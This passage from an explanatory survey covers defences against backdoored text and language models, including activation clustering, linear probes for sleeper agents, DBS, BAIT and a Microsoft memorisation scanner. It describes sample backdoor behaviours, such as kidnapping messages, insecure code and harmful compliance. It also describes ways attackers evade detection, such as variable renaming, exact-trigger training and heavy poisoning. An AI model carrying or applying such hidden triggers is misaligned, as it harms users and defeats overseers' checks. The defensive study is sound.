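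Some triggers are a writing style or a type of sentence structure, so there is no word to delete. A defender could rewrite the whole input, for example by paraphrasing it or translating it into another language and back. Like rebuilding a whole picture, this risks losing details. A paraphrase can also keep the style that acts as the trigger.

### Looking for poison in the activations

Activation clustering found poisoned film reviews without error, but it examined one class at a time. A code summarisation model has no classes, so *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* describes splitting the entire dataset into two clusters. With 5% of the data poisoned and a fixed piece of code as the trigger, the smaller cluster contained 46% of the examples and none of the poisoned ones. Spectral signatures found 91% of the poisoned examples on the same task at the same poisoning rate, so the poison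 evidently left a trace that clustering missed.

Renaming variables hid the poison from both methods. Spectral signatures found only 2.7% of the examples poisoned this way. Three software engineers who read samples of the training data found every poisoned example with the fixed code but only 4.45% of those with renamed variables.

Backdoors can also leave a clear internal trace in large language models. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. The study uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, although these features did not always control the change of language. The researchers knew the trigger when they chose the features, so the study does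 not show that a defender without that knowledge could find the trace.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) studies backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. Adding the trigger to a harmful request moved its activations closer to those of harmless requests and away from those of the same request without the trigger. Activation clustering could therefore group triggered requests with harmless ones and miss them.

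Another option is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of a model's activations, using learned weights, and flags the prompt if the sum exceeds a threshold. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an AUROC above 0.99 for probes on "sleeper agents", language models trained to misbehave only under a hidden condition. Some of these probes used general pairs of contrasting examples that did not contain the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) objects that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor. These points can both be right, because a defender may be able to build the probe without the trigger, but the probe only reacts once a triggered prompt arrives. It therefore screens prompts at run time, as STRIP does, rather than filtering training data, and its false alarm rate on everyday prompts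 matters more than its AUROC.

### Searching for a trigger made of tokens

To make trigger inversion work on text, DBS, the method of Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, replaces each unknown trigger token with a mixture of the entire vocabulary:

mixture = Σ αⱼ · e(cⱼ), where αⱼ = exp(wⱼ / λ) / Σₖ exp(wₖ / λ)

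Here e(cⱼ) is the embedding of token j, and the search uses gradients to adjust the weights w. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, so each position in the trigger has that many weights. A mixture can fool the model without matching any real token. A low temperature λ addresses this by putting nearly all the weight on one token, while a high temperature spreads it over many.

A search that starts at a low temperature easily gets stuck on the wrong token. DBS starts high and lowers the temperature in stages, as long as the mixture still makes the model assign the clean texts to the candidate class. When this fails, DBS tries a random change and then returns to a higher temperature. This works because the real trigger should succeed at every temperature, so a poor result means the search has gone wrong.

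DBS needs full access to the model and a small set of clean texts. In its designers' tests on 1,584 text models from the TrojAI programme and 120 models with stealthier attacks, it was more accurate than four other methods, with a maximum lead of 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the method. Repairing models with the recovered triggers lowered attack success from 98.7% to 5.8%.

Longer triggers remain difficult to recover. *CSO-LLM* (2026) compares inversion methods on language models used as classifiers, including Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. Several earlier methods recovered a one-token trigger in some settings but did much worse on a three-word phrase. PICCOLO, another 2022 method, could not be tested on the one-token trigger because its list of candidate tokens did not include that token.

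Text also has natural shortcuts, like the deer antlers that ABS found in pictures. Adding "magnificent" to a review correctly pushes any sentiment classifier towards "positive". *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) proposes excluding such words from the search. To identify them, the defender needs clean prompts for every answer that might be the attacker's target, which is practical for sentiment but not for free text.

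### Inverting the target instead of the trigger

Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT* (2025), first tried to search for the trigger and the target text together. On a backdoored model with 7 billion parameters, four search methods all ended with a loss of about 4.5, while the real trigger and target gave 0.1. BAIT therefore searches only for the target.

A language model predicts each token from the prompt and the tokens it has already written. If every poisoned example ends in the same sentence, the model learns that sentence as a sequence and, given its first token, tends to produce the rest even when the prompt contains no trigger. An image classifier doesn't have this weakness because it outputs a single label.

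Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound on this tendency. Let Q(t) be the average probability of the target's token t when the earlier target tokens are already in place:

Q(t) ≳ ε · α^(2t/m) / [ε · α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε) · (1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1)]

The poisoned share of the data is ε, the target has m tokens and the vocabulary has |V|. The average probability of the full response is α for poisoned examples and β for clean ones. With a large vocabulary, the second term in the bound's denominator almost vanishes, which leaves about α^((t+1)/m). For α = 0.8 and a ten-token target, the bound is still 0.78 at the last token. The poisoned share has almost no effect on this result. The proof assumes that the target never appears in clean data, which may not hold well for a target that starts with common words.

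BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of a possible target. It adds the token after each of 20 clean prompts, averages the model's predictions and extends the sequence one token at a time. If several continuations seem plausible, it looks one step ahead. In one test, the target began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the model's average probability across the 20 prompts was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". But no likely token followed "are", while "kidnapped" followed "have" with a probability of 0.99. BAIT flags a model if the average probability along the best sequence exceeds 0.9.

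BAIT's average AUROC was 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for the methods that searched for trigger and target together. The comparison included 110 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that the team had trained, half of them clean. The published precision and recall imply that BAIT raised one false alarm and missed one backdoor among these 110 models. It made no errors on 20 larger models, the biggest with 70 billion parameters. It also flagged three OpenAI models that the researchers had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. For these, it used only the 20 most likely tokens at each step.

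An attacker who altered 40% of the training data lowered the score to 0.89, just below the threshold. The attack reduced the quality of clean answers by a third, and the target appeared in 9% of answers to prompts without the trigger. A clean model trained on the same data scored 0.35, so a lower threshold would have caught this attack but might also have caused more false alarms.

BAIT did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft tested it on their own models. It detected 92% of backdoors in Phi-4-mini, 77% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 43% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. These rates don't correspond to whole numbers of the 12, 12 and 6 models listed, but they would fit 13, 13 and 7, so each group may include a clean model. BAIT often returned text that scored higher than the real target, and it needed a second language model to judge which results looked suspicious.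 On Gemma models with only 270 million parameters, it did not finish within 24 hours, probably because of their large vocabulary.

### Making a model reveal its poisoned examples

The Microsoft scanner looks for the trigger in text the model has memorised, rather than through a gradient search. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the team found that they memorise poisoned examples especially strongly. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. The model then writes the message, which is often a poisoned training example that includes the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model chooses its words. The trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs on average, depending on the type of model.

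The scanner then collects strings that recur in these outputs, cuts them into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, and adds each candidate to a few ordinary prompts. It scores each candidate by a weighted sum:

loss = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · likelihood of the normal answer

Attention measures how much the model draws on one token when it processes another. A backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt, so attention from the prompt to the trigger is low. The trigger also makes the output more predictable, which lowers its entropy. STRIP uses this low entropy as its signal too. The normal answer becomes unlikely because the backdoor replaces it. The scanner keeps the ten candidate triggers with the lowest loss and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

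Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It found a working trigger in 36 of the 41 models that repeated a fixed phrase, and in five of the six that wrote insecure code. One of those five triggers looked nothing like the original but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

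The abstract states that the scanner needs no prior knowledge of the target behaviour, but this is true only of the first two steps. The final check measured repeated answers for the fixed phrase, and for the insecure code it used a program that finds security flaws. The weights in the loss also differed between the two tasks. A defender who doesn't know what to look for would have to run a separate check for each kind of harm, and could miss a harm that nobody had thought to measure.

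The scanner doesn't need to find an exact copy of the trigger, because part of a trigger often works. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* also reports that other words could replace the original trigger. But Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could remove this advantage by training the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

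### Triggers that are a topic or a situation

A model might also misbehave whenever a conversation turns to a certain subject. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to users who express an obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. The researchers sampled 512 short texts from the model without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a book title that would not have activated the backdoor. This tests the idea behind the Microsoft scanner rather than the complete scanner, but there was no recurring string for the scanner to find.

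The researchers then ranked the same texts by their own measure, based on the model's activations. The Harry Potter question came second out of 512, between two meaningless strings of numbers. An investigator who read the top few results might have noticed the subject, but not the condition that activates the backdoor.

*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* works backwards from the bad behaviour. It searches for a change to the activations that produces the behaviour, then tries to interpret that change as a topic or situation. The method recovered the triggers of simple test models but failed in more realistic ones. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a backdoored model to state its own trigger.

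BAIT doesn't depend on the form of the trigger, but it needs a fixed target. In *MetaBackdoor*, it failed to detect backdoors triggered by input length, either finding no target or returning unrelated text. It raised no false alarms on the clean models in that test.

### How the trade-offs change

The table compares what each adapted method needs and how often it disturbs clean inputs or flags clean models.

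| Method | Largest model tested | Clean data | Access to the model | Errors on clean inputs or models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP for text | 4.1 million parameters | Held-out texts, without labels for most tasks | Output probabilities | Defender's choice, usually 3% of inputs |
| ONION | About 110 million | Labelled texts to set the threshold | Labels only | Deletes words from 29% of clean film reviews |
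| BAIT | 70 billion | 20 prompts | Output probabilities | 1 of 55 clean models of 7 to 8 billion parameters |
| Microsoft scanner | 14 billion | 27 simple questions, or 20 coding prompts | Full | 0 of 13 clean models |

Scanning a language model takes much less clean data than repairing an image classifier with Neural Cleanse. BAIT and the Microsoft scanner check whether the model gives a similar response to different prompts, so they don't have to learn what normal inputs look like. But neither repairs the model, and a defender who wanted to retrain it would still need suitable data.

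Both scanners also use a fixed threshold instead of comparing classes. This avoids the problem that makes Neural Cleanse useless when there are only two classes, but the same threshold has to work for models of different sizes and kinds. BAIT's weaker results on Microsoft's models suggest that it may not.

Searching many possible answers still takes time, but that time now depends on the size of the vocabulary rather than the number of classes. BAIT took about five minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 40 minutes for one of the same size with 256,000. Even the longer time is far less than the days that Neural Cleanse could need for a large face recogniser.

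Access to the model matters more than it did for image classifiers, because many people use language models only through a company's servers. They can't run the Microsoft scanner, which needs the model's attention values. They can run BAIT if the company reveals token probabilities, and ONION if they can edit their own prompts. But ONION was designed for short texts such as reviews and news items, and it would delete many more harmless words from a long prompt full of names, code and unusual words.
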